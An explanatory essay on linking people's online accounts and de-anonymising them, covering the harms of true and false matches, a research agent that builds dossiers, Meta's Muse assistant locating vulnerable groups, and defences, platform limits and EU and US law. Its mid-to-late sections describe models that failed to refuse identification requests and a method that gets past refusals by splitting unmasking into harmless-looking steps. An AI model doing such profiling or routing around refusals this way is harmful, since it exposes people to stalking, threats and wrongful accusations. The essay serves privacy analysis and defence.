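Blackmailers can threaten people without a reliable match. In 2015, hackers published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Extortionists then emailed people in the records. Some wrote that they had found the recipient's Facebook page and would message the friends listed there. They may have been bluffing, since the same email could go to thousands of people, but the threat was frightening because such a link was plausible.

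Twitter confirmed in August 2022 that a flaw had let anyone enter an email address or phone number and learn which account it belonged to. Somebody had used the flaw to collect data on a reported 5.4 million accounts and offered the data for sale. This was large-scale automated linking, and it relied on much the same kind of lookup that Goga and colleagues used to get their ground truth. Such data helps scammers target people, because a scammer who knows which account belongs to a phone number can mention the owner's posts in a text message. There is no documentation in this case of any fraud that followed.

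A link can also reveal someone's sexuality. A senior official of the US Catholic bishops' conference resigned in 2021 after a Catholic news outlet, The Pillar, linked him to a phone that had used the gay dating app Grindr. The outlet had location records of the kind that data companies sell. The records didn't include names, but the phone's movements matched places connected with him. The Pillar re-identified a phone rather than a social media account, but the consequences would have been the same.

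In the cases that ended in killings, the attackers seem to have needed only an address. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid an internet search company, Docusearch, to find out where a woman he was obsessed with worked. The company had someone phone her under a pretext to get the answer, and the man shot her as she left her job. After the murder of the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025, an FBI affidavit described notebooks, belonging to the man charged, that listed dozens of officials and eleven people-search services. People-search sites join records automatically, so automated matching may have played a part. The affidavit does not show that it did, and politicians' addresses are often easy to find in other ways.

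Getting someone fired usually takes even less effort. In November 2025 Reuters counted more than 600 people in the United States whom employers had dismissed, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined for comments about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Campaigners had gathered posts and publicised where the people who wrote them worked. These cases didn't depend on a classifier, since a person can find the employer by hand when someone posts under their own name. A classifier could expose more people, because it would also reach those who post under another name.

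### Links that a government can demand

A government can often ask people which accounts are theirs instead of inferring it. Since 2019, the US visa application form has asked for the screen names applicants used on social media in the previous five years. In June 2025, the State Department also told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public. Matching software would be useful only for finding accounts that an applicant leaves out.

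Press reports in March 2025 described a State Department programme called Catch and Revoke, which would use AI to look for posts by student visa holders that appeared to support Hamas. The reports did not allege that the programme would match accounts automatically.

Associations of academics sued over the arrest and deportation of pro-Palestinian students and scholars. In July 2025 a senior Homeland Security official testified in the case that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. In September 2025 the judge ruled that the government had violated the right to free speech. The evidence showed that officials can use a dossier compiled by private individuals, so someone exposed by one group may later have to deal with another, though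 it didn't show that software had linked anyone's accounts.

Critics who use pseudonyms are harder to put on such a list, but the government can ask the network who they are. In 2025 Homeland Security subpoenaed Meta to find out who ran accounts that reported immigration raids in a Pennsylvania county. It withdrew the subpoena in January 2026 after the account holder challenged it in court.

Lermen and colleagues expect language models to reduce the need for such requests. Futurism's *Your Identity Are Belong to Us* quotes their warnings that governments could unmask dissidents, journalists and activists, companies could attach forum posts to customer profiles for advertising, and criminals could tailor scams to many victims at once. They are predicting these uses from what the method can do, not reporting ones that have happened.

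### A dossier for $100

The best evidence of how much a stranger can now find out about someone comes from an experiment on consenting participants. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. The Russian security journalist Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that the agent starts with a name and a detail that distinguishes the person from namesakes. A stalker also starts with a known person and looks for what they keep private. The extra detail also helps the agent avoid much of the difficulty that made the classifiers fail in Goga and colleagues' tests.

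The researchers compiled dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photos, and each cost about $100 on average. Participants rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

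The agent found some things the volunteers thought they had hidden. It worked out from dates that two of one participant's relationships had overlapped, and the participant confirmed an affair. It found another participant's home address because the family's email domain contained an abbreviation of the street and the house number. It connected a third with her father, a colonel, although neither had written publicly about the other. It also linked pseudonymous accounts to their owners, which earlier methods could do only under favourable conditions.

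To compare the agent with professionals, the researchers hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering their family, relationships, homes and other details. The investigators could use their usual databases and AI tools.

| | Average cost per volunteer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
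| Investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The first two rows give the paper's main result, that the agent matches investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. But seven people are a small sample, and the investigators couldn't interview anyone or visit a place, as they normally would. The result applies only to searching online, and even there I would treat the factor of 18 as approximate.

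The cost matters because it determines who is worth investigating. Thirty hours of work at $72 an hour costs about $2,200, compared with $100 for the agent. An angry former partner who would never spend $2,200 might spend $100. Without the agent, compiling dossiers on all 10,000 members of an organisation would cost about $22 million and take 150 years of full-time work. With it, the cost would be $1 million. A government could already afford the $22 million, but hardly anyone could organise that much work.

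### How serious is the risk, and to whom?

Twenty-seven percent of participants saw a high potential for harm in what the agent had found. *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, says this covers serious harm to themselves or people close to them. With 89 answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

Who volunteered matters more than that margin. People with a dangerous secret, such as someone hiding from a violent relative, are unlikely to let researchers investigate them, so the figure could be too low for them. But people who join such a study may also have an unusual amount of information online. *Profiling for Pennies* deliberately chose people like this, testing 30 first authors of papers at a computer science conference because scholars have so much reliable public information. We also don't know why about 50 of the volunteers never completed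 the questionnaire. A dossier might have upset or bored them.

The 30 hours are a guess by people who already knew the answers, most of whom don't investigate others for a living. The accuracy score also calls for caution, because 97% of participants found at least one mistake. Antipov describes a closer check of 20 dossiers, in which about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be confirmed or refuted.

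These figures are compatible. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, a dossier of about 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake. Participants judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious damage. At that rate, there would be nearly one seriously harmful mistake for every two dossiers of that length. A text of 12,800 words probably contains more than 115 statements.

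In one harmless false match, the agent concluded that a Facebook page a family had made for its cat belonged to the participant's sister. In another mistake, it wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating his achievements, which he said could ruin a career. A reader who has checked several statements in a dossier and found them true has little reason to doubt a false one.

The volunteers' consent also didn't cover everyone in the dossiers. One dossier described a father who had disappeared, and another described a relative in a psychiatric institution. Friend lists raise the same problem, because a person who makes their list public also exposes their friends.

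### Meta's Muse

Paleka and colleagues did not release their agent, but on 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a general assistant that can send emails, book trips, shop for its user and search posts on Meta's own networks. Journalists at Hunterbrook spent two days testing what Muse would reveal about other people. Their findings appear in *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026).

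They asked Muse to find members of particular groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents, immigration agents, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It used posts, comments, self-descriptions, and current and former screen names from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and sometimes added a full name or an employer from the web.

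In separate tests, Muse linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner, matched a private Instagram profile to a real person through the screen name and public information elsewhere, and identified someone whom news outlets had left unnamed for fear of reprisals. Using former screen names to link accounts is especially awkward for people who changed theirs to separate two parts of their lives.

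So a product on general release did link accounts automatically. Its reliability is unknown, because a few successes don't give an error rate. In these cases a false match could be as dangerous as a true one, since someone who threatens an alleged dissident or undocumented immigrant is unlikely to check first. Hunterbrook also has an affiliated investment fund that can trade on its stories, which gives it a financial interest in striking results, although that doesn't make them wrong.

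Meta's terms forbid using its AI services to violate privacy or carry out surveillance, and the company said at launch that it had designed Muse with security and privacy in mind. Muse refused some of the journalists' requests, but inconsistently. The safeguards Meta describes, such as a separate virtual machine for each user and a second agent that monitors Muse's internet access, mainly protect the person using Muse and do little for the people Muse looks up.

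A few days later *WIRED* reported on Muse's memory. *Ник. Имя. Работа. Друзья. Марк Цукерберг решил деанонимизировать планету* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the internal instructions the magazine had examined. About once an hour, Muse creates or updates a page for each important person in the user's life. A page can include where the person lives and works, their history with the user, recent arguments and how close the two are. Under the instructions, Muse should rely on evidence and not guess. A friend described in these memories may never have used Muse and can't delete them, though the user can.

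Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points out that Meta has 3.9 billion users who could feed such a memory. That is an upper limit, not the number who use Muse. The pages are also meant for one user, so they are less of a threat than a public dossier unless they leak. A leak is plausible, since in September an outside researcher found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to another user's virtual machine, including emails and files.

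### Profiles that merge two people

A correct link exposes something that a person really did. After a wrong one, they have to answer for a stranger.

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over the sale of internet and social media data for checking job applicants. Spokeo, a people-search company, assembled profiles from hundreds of sources, including social networks, and had marketed them to recruiters. The FTC alleged that Spokeo had failed to make sure that its information was accurate or that buyers used it lawfully. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle.

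Thomas Robins had sued the same company in 2010. His profile described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and plenty of money. He said all of this was false and that he was out of work and looking for a job. The seemingly flattering mistakes could make him look overqualified, too expensive and less willing to move, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted when the case reached the Supreme Court. The lawsuit didn't establish whether Spokeo had merged him with another man or made the errors another way. In 2016 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't examined whether the harm was concrete, and in 2017 the lower court decided that it was.

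In a 2018 complaint, the FTC alleged that the tenant-screening company RealPage linked applicants to criminal records if the surname was identical and the first name, middle name or date of birth was similar. Such a rule can match an applicant with a common surname to many other people's records. RealPage paid $3 million. In 2023 the people-search companies TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate paid $5.8 million after the FTC accused them of suggesting that people had criminal records when they had only traffic tickets, and of doing too little to ensure accuracy.

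The credit agency TransUnion checked customers against a US government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers by first and last name only. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed him as a potential match. His lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business had suffered a concrete harm. By this reasoning, a false match in a database harms nobody until someone else sees it. Critics could reply that the other 6,332 people faced the same risk and had been lucky so far.

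Wrong face matches have similar effects. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, alleging that its system had produced thousands of false matches with suspected shoplifters. Staff followed customers and in one case searched an eleven-year-old girl. People make the same mistake without software. After a white nationalist march in Charlottesville in 2017, internet users relied on a similar face and a matching affiliation to identify a bearded man in an "Arkansas Engineering" T-shirt as a particular engineering professor at the University of Arkansas. The professor had been about a thousand miles away. Strangers published his address and demanded his dismissal.

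An employer who ran a profile matcher on job applicants would routinely link some of them to other people's profiles, especially if most applicants had no account on the network. An applicant linked to the wrong profile, most likely someone with a common name, could lose the job over another person's posts and never learn why.

### When linking helps

Linking accounts can protect people from impersonation and fraud. A program that finds two profiles with the same name and photo may have found an impersonator, and someone who gets messages from an attractive stranger can check whether the photo belongs to another person. US prosecutors say that North Korean IT workers have used stolen and invented identities to get remote jobs at American companies. Linking several such applicants' profiles could expose the group. Social networks also need to recognise scammers who return after a ban, but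 they can use phone numbers, payment details and login records, so nobody else needs to be able to link accounts for this purpose.

Journalists have traced fugitives this way. One case appears in Skai.gr's *Όταν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη καταργεί το δικαίωμα στην ανωνυμία* (2026), a Greek version of an essay by James Harkin, director of the Centre for Investigative Journalism in London. Daniela Klette, a former member of the West German terrorist group the Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for decades. A journalist from the investigative group Bellingcat ran a photo from her wanted notice through face-search tools, which repeatedly returned photos of a woman in Berlin's capoeira scene who went by another name. Police announced Klette's arrest in February 2024. A historian working with another Bellingcat researcher used face recognition to identify the probable gunman in a notorious photograph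 of the Holocaust.

Harkin also gives less reassuring examples. The *New York Times* argued after an investigation that the computer scientist Adam Back was probably the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, which Back denies. An amateur believes that an AI tool he built has identified the Zodiac Killer. If either claim is wrong, someone has been publicly tied to another person's fortune or murders and cannot easily disprove the link.

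Tracing missing people has a similar difficulty. Volunteers at events run by Trace Labs, a Canadian nonprofit, search public sources for people the police have listed as missing, and the findings go to the police. But some missing adults have left on purpose, perhaps to escape the relative looking for them. The Red Cross avoids this problem with Trace the Face, a website for families separated by war and migration. It shows photos of the people searching, so a missing relative who recognises one can decide whether to respond.

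Research on migration between networks also requires linking accounts, but its results, like those of Quelle and colleagues, don't have to include information about any individual.

### May anyone combine what is already public?

The simplest defence of linking is that it uses only what people chose to publish. In 2016 a Danish student and his collaborators released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including their screen names and their answers to questions about sex and politics. He told critics that the data was already public. This defence has some merit. Journalism, history and research all depend on combining separately available facts, and a rule against doing so would protect the powerful as well as the vulnerable. It would also be odd to let anyone read two posts but forbid them to connect the two.

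One reply is that scattered information is not public in the same sense as a dossier. In 1989 the US Supreme Court refused a request for the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record, even though the entries came from public records. The Court saw a vast difference between files spread across courthouses and a single computerised summary, and it used the phrase "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when records are hard to search. Paleka and colleagues find a similar idea in a 2014 European ruling that ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts. The notice was lawful and stayed online, but search engines let anyone combine it with other information about him.

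Practical obscurity describes what people lose, but it is a weaker argument for why they should keep it. If they were protected only because their information was hard to find and combine, one could say that nobody was entitled to that protection.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that the setting in which someone shares information always creates expectations about who passes it on, to whom, about whom, what kind of information it is, and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell an employer. On this view, Nora has a complaint when somebody sends Kiln Hare's posts to her college, even though the forum had no password, because the forum's readers and the college's managers are different audiences with different power over her.

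Nissenbaum accepts that a new practice can violate old expectations and still be better than the one it replaces, so her theory doesn't condemn every new technology. But she asks the practice's defenders to show that it serves the purposes of the setting or some more important value. Finding Klette arguably meets that requirement, while finding a woman's new address for a former partner doesn't. The theory is less useful when people disagree about the purposes themselves, as many do about whether an employer should read an applicant's posts.

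Companies have faced these expectations too. In July 2026 Meta introduced a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and create AI images of that person. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the company should ask people first or leave them to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature within days, according to *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026). The pictures were already public, but many people evidently didn't regard that as permission to use them this way.

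Paleka and colleagues asked their participants a similar question after they had read their own dossiers. All the participants had agreed to be profiled, and 42% of them thought an AI assistant should usually refuse to profile somebody, while 14% thought it should usually help.

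## What can users, platforms and the law do about it?

People can make their accounts harder to link by hiding an attribute, using a different value for it on each network, or choosing a value that many others share. These steps make the attribute less useful for matching because they lower its availability, consistency and discriminability, respectively.

Some changes help much more than others. The invented weights that gave the two Nora Veldins a 76% probability of being one person produce these results if she alters one of her profiles:

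| What Nora changes | Log-odds | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.15 | 76% |
| Takes an unrelated screen name (score 0.40) | +0.55 | 63% |
| Removes her city | +0.15 | 54% |
| Hides her friends | −1.85 | 14% |
| All three | −3.45 | 3% |

The weights are made up, but Goga and colleagues' real classifier also relied heavily on common friends.

### Showing less

Hiding the friend list is probably the best first step for someone like Nora, who uses her own name. However, this also makes it harder for old acquaintances to recognize her, because they use shared friends to tell her from other people with the same name. Her friends may also unintentionally reveal their connection to her if their own lists are public.

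Leaving the city off a profile helps people with common names most. Someone searching for Anna Holt could no longer narrow 300 candidates to the four in Leeds. A person with a unique name gains almost nothing, because nobody else shares it. In either case, a few posts about the local market or bus service can reveal the city.

Deleting old posts also leaves less to compare. In Lermen and colleagues' film test, people were far easier to link if they had discussed many of the same films in both places. But deletion doesn't remove copies that archives, data companies or AI developers have already made, so it protects mainly against people who start looking later.

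### Varying more

An unrelated screen name is safer than an altered one, because a classifier can often recognise nora_clay7 as a version of nora_clay. Nora could let a password manager generate a random string, which would avoid the habits that Zafarani and Liu's method detects. The string's extreme rarity would help a classifier link her accounts only if she reused it.

Friends can't guess such a name, so she has to tell them. She also leaves nora_clay free for an impersonator on the second network. Changing the name of an old account works poorly because web archives keep copies of profile pages, other people's replies still mention the former name, and Meta's Muse has used former screen names to find people. An account that had an unrelated name from the start is much better protected.

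Using a different photo on each network prevents someone from linking the accounts by searching for copies of the same picture, but face recognition can still link two different portraits. To prevent that, the user has to keep a recognisable face off at least one profile, which may put people off on a dating site or a professional network. Even then, a friend may upload a picture of the user.

The email address and phone number behind an account don't appear on its profile, but they can link accounts more reliably than anything that does. Goga and colleagues used email addresses to establish which accounts really belonged to the same person. A pseudonymous account therefore needs its own email address, and preferably no phone number, since friends may upload address books that include the user's number.

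A new pseudonym isn't enough to prevent linking if the person's habits stay the same. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories by time, and their program could link most of them back together.

### Standing out less

If Nora wants a name she can remember on both networks, a common one is safer than a rare one, because more strangers are likely to use it too. On the travel forums that Liu and colleagues studied, many accounts with the same screen name belonged to different people.

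I would still rank using a common screen name below using unrelated names. A common name hides Nora only from a program that has little other information about her, and having the same friends or photo on both accounts can still distinguish her from others with that name. A careless employer may also attribute another user's posts to her. Common names are often taken, and the number she adds to get one may make it distinctive.

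People can't easily do the same with their real names. Someone with a rare surname could use an initial or a middle name, but that would make them harder for everyone to find, including old friends and customers.

### Can software disguise a face?

Cloaking software makes small changes to a photo's pixels that people hardly notice but that cause a face-recognition program to compute a different embedding. If someone fills a gallery with cloaked photos of Nora, the gallery stores misleading embeddings under her name, and the program should fail to recognise her in an ordinary picture. The person cloaking the photos can't know which program will be used on them, so the software selects changes that mislead several known programs. The protection depends on those changes misleading other programs too.

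The best-known tool, presented in *Fawkes* (2020), had half a million downloads by April 2021. Its developers reported that it protected users more than 95% of the time. *LowKey* (2021), which presents a rival tool, objects that the Fawkes tests on commercial services used a gallery of only 50 images. It also argues that protection succeeds only if the right person is missing from the top 50 results, since a human may look through them. LowKey's developers reported that their tool reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

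Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They point out that users cloak a photo once, before they publish it, and the photo then has to fool every program that anyone builds later. They found that someone who had collected cloaked photos could defeat the cloaking by waiting for a better recogniser. Someone with access to the cloaking tool didn't have to wait. They could train a program on cloaked photos to ignore the changes, and could also detect which photos had been cloaked.

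Better cloaking can't solve this, because updating the tool doesn't change photos that others have already copied. *Ulixes* (2020) proposes another cloaking method, but a later version accepts this criticism and says protection needs a strategy that doesn't depend on poisoning a gallery. Cloaking may defeat a search today, but people could end up worse off if they rely on it and publish photos they would otherwise have kept private.

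### Can software disguise a text?

Language models can find clues to a writer's identity in a text, and they can also rewrite the text to remove them. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested how well such rewriting protects people. They started with 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published and kept the 53 in which an AI agent had found verifiable evidence of who was speaking. They rewrote these transcripts in several ways and asked three models with web search to identify the speakers again.

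A method called AURA first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the speaker, such as an unusual project. It rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and records which passages had to change. It then generates several replacements for those passages and chooses the version that leaks the least identifying information.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
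|---|---|---|
| Removing names and other standard identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges in the middle column show the results for the three attacking models. The last column shows what share of the connections between a speaker's background and their statements another model could still recover.

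The detailed instructions protected people less than the brief ones. The detailed ones specified what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model apparently kept much of the context that identified the speaker. Replacing words at random gave complete protection, but only by making the text useless.

AURA offers the best compromise here, but its protection isn't guaranteed. The attackers identified nobody in 53 transcripts, but the true identification rate could still be about 5%. They were also older or smaller models than Claude Fable 5.2, which Desai and colleagues tested. On the other hand, all 53 speakers were known to be identifiable, so their transcripts were harder to protect than typical ones.

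*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested many anonymisation tools on invented texts about people with realistic combinations of characteristics. Even the best tools missed identifiers written in unusual ways and left in indirect clues that together could identify someone.

Kiln Hare could apply the same idea by hand. She could say that she teaches a craft in the north of England, instead of saying that she teaches pottery in Leeds and has a twin. If one in 200 of the region's roughly 15 million inhabitants teaches a craft, the number of people who fit her description would rise from about eight to about 75,000. But other potters would find her advice less useful, and she couldn't talk about her twin.

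A rewriting tool for a forum would also have to keep track of what a user has already revealed, because a post that is harmless by itself may identify her when someone combines it with two years of her other posts. If the tool runs on a company's servers, she has to trust that company with the original text. Li and colleagues got similar results with models that people can download and run themselves, which avoids this problem.

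### What platforms control

Networks can prevent some links that users can't. In April 2018, Facebook stopped letting people search for accounts by phone number and email address, after admitting that people had used the feature to copy public profiles on a large scale. But its tool for importing contacts remained open to similar abuse until 2019. In 2021 somebody published the phone numbers of about 533 million Facebook users, and the Irish data protection authority later fined Meta €265 million.

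Platforms need to limit how often anyone can use a lookup feature that serves a real purpose. In 2025, researchers at the University of Vienna checked more than 100 million phone numbers an hour on WhatsApp and found 3.5 billion accounts. Meta tightened its limits after they reported the problem. Rate limits can stop someone from copying a whole network, but they do little to protect a small community. If a network allowed 1,000 lookups a day per account, someone with 1,000 fake accounts would need almost ten years to find 3.5 billion people, but only about two hours to collect the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in Lermen and colleagues' main test.

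Technical limits matter partly because the law on scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, is uncertain. In 2022 a US appeals court held that the company hiQ probably didn't break the federal anti-hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Another ruling in the same dispute found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's terms of use, but a scraper that never logs in may not have agreed to any terms.

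Private defaults may protect more people than optional privacy settings, because many users never change the defaults. In 2021, BuzzFeed News reporters found President Biden's account on the payment app Venmo in less than ten minutes by following public friend lists. Venmo then had no setting to hide these lists, but it added one within weeks. A network could go further by removing a person from other people's public lists when she hides her own, so that her privacy doesn't depend on all her friends' choices.

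Restrictions on access also affect independent researchers. Quelle and colleagues could search every Bluesky account because Bluesky publishes its data, and would have had much more trouble on a closed network. When X began charging for access, many academic projects lost their source of data, while companies with enough money could pay. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow public posts.

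The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. Vetting researchers and requiring them to keep data secure seems better than giving access to everybody or nobody, though researchers without an institution may still not get access.

### What AI developers can refuse

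AI developers can forbid people from using their models to link accounts, and can train the models to refuse. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit profiling people or collecting their private information without authorisation, and building face-recognition databases without consent. A company can close accounts that break such rules, but only if it notices the misuse.

Models have not reliably refused even simple requests to identify someone. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, three models received 2,862 requests to identify the speaker of a transcript and refused none of them.

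Lermen and colleagues doubt that better refusals would be enough, because their method never has to ask a model to unmask anybody. Each step, such as summarising posts or ranking the summaries, looks harmless on its own, and recruiters and librarians routinely make similar requests. Refusing all of them would make a model much less useful, and judging each one separately wouldn't reveal that together they serve to identify someone.

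A company could look for patterns across many requests. Lermen and colleagues suggest such monitoring, along with setting rate limits, detecting scrapers and restricting bulk exports of user data. Somebody who summarises 89,000 strangers' accounts should be easier to notice than somebody who looks up one former partner. But monitoring means the company examines its customers' work, and it doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

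### When is a profile personal data in Europe?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. A public profile under Nora's real name is personal data, even though anyone can read it. Screen names and other online identifiers can also make a person identifiable.

It is harder to say whether a pseudonymous account counts. Under the regulation, this depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost, time and available technology. The forum that hosts Kiln Hare may have her email address. A stranger who copied her posts might once have argued that identifying her would take too much work, but that argument is weaker now that an AI agent can attempt it for a few dollars.

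The EU's highest court clarified the test in September 2025, in a dispute over comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the writers' names. The press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU, sets out three findings:

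- Personal opinions relate to the people who express them, so the regulator didn't have to analyse their content or purpose to show this.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everybody in every case. If a recipient really can't identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
- The agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depends on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the data. What Deloitte could do is irrelevant to that duty.

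The court sent the case back to a lower court. The ruling interpreted the data protection rules for EU institutions. It also guides private companies because the GDPR defines personal data in the same words, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains.

The second finding probably offers little help to a company that links accounts, because the company couldn't easily argue that it had no means of identifying people while running a program designed to identify them. The finding matters more to a company that holds pseudonymous posts for another purpose, because that company might avoid some duties until linking becomes a realistic possibility.

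In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily be personal data for one company just because another could identify the person. The member states rejected this change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition. A Council of the EU working paper proposes moving the test of reasonably likely means from the GDPR's introductory text into its own article, and asking Europe's data protection authorities when pseudonymisation prevents identification.

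These changes are not yet law. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its position, and a November entry in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage still describes the changes as planned. The original definition therefore still applies as of December 2026.

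A company that links Europeans' accounts needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people it links. It generally has to tell them within a month that it has their data, and they can object or ask for the data to be deleted. They can also demand corrections, so someone wrongly linked to an account has a right to have the match removed, but these rights are of little use to people who never learn that a match exists.

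### Clearview AI and the problem of enforcement

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned selling or using AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban doesn't cover names, posts or friend lists, or collecting pictures of one particular person.

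Clearview AI, an American company that sells face search to police, shows how hard such rules are to enforce. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it under the GDPR. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that the fines total about €100 million and that the company has ignored them. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, as the Austrian privacy group noyb points out in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), so regulators have little to seize.

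In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and noyb argues that these could apply to executives personally, especially if they travel to Europe. The complaint could show whether the threat of prosecution works where fines have not, but only if Austrian prosecutors take up the case.

In the UK, the dispute is still over whether the regulator had the power to act. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and upheld three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

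Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days in October 2026. UK law covers a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argues that work for foreign governments lies outside UK law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, replies that only governments can claim such immunity (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Even if the Commissioner wins, the first tribunal still has to decide whether the fine was justified, more than four years after he imposed it.

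### What American law covers

American law regulates particular kinds and uses of data. The strictest rule for face matching is Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a private company to get a person's written consent before recording the geometry of their face, and lets the person sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Neither law restricts matching by names or friends.

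Lawsuits under such laws have changed what Clearview sells. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed not to offer its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. A later settlement would have given the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, since it didn't have enough money to pay them, but a federal appeals court threw that deal out in July 2026. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the court called the benefits for people outside a few states "meager" and held that somebody representing those people should have agreed to the deal. The judges also thought the lawyers had designed it largely to keep their chance of a big payment, according to Bilyk's *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say* (2026).

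The Fair Credit Reporting Act addresses false matches more directly. A company that supplies reports for decisions about jobs, credit, insurance or housing must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. An employer who wants to reject an applicant because of such a report must first show the applicant the report. The cases against Spokeo relied on this act. It usually doesn't cover an employer who runs a matching program itself, because no other company supplies a report. It also doesn't usually cover a neighbour who looks someone up out of curiosity. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many more data brokers as reporting agencies, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

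Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use a state website called DROP to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, more than 500 companies in all. Since August, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days and delete the data they hold on the people who made them.

However, California's definition of personal information excludes information people have made available to the general public. A broker may therefore be able to keep Nora's name, screen name and city if it copied them from a public profile, but not an email address it bought from a shop. The exception doesn't cover face data collected without her knowledge. Hiding profile details and asking brokers to delete their data therefore work better together than alone.

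### An acquaintance, a data broker and a state

Whether these measures work depends on who is looking:

| Measure | Acquaintance | Data broker | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding friends | Helps | Helps little if the broker has many other lists | Fails if the network hands over the list |
| Unrelated names and faceless photos | Helps | Helps, unless the accounts share an email address or phone number | Fails against login records |
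| A common screen name | Helps little | Helps, but invites false matches | Helps little |
| Cloaked photos | Fails | May work until recognition improves | May work until recognition improves |
| Rewritten posts | Helps, unless the story is familiar | Helps | Fails against login records |
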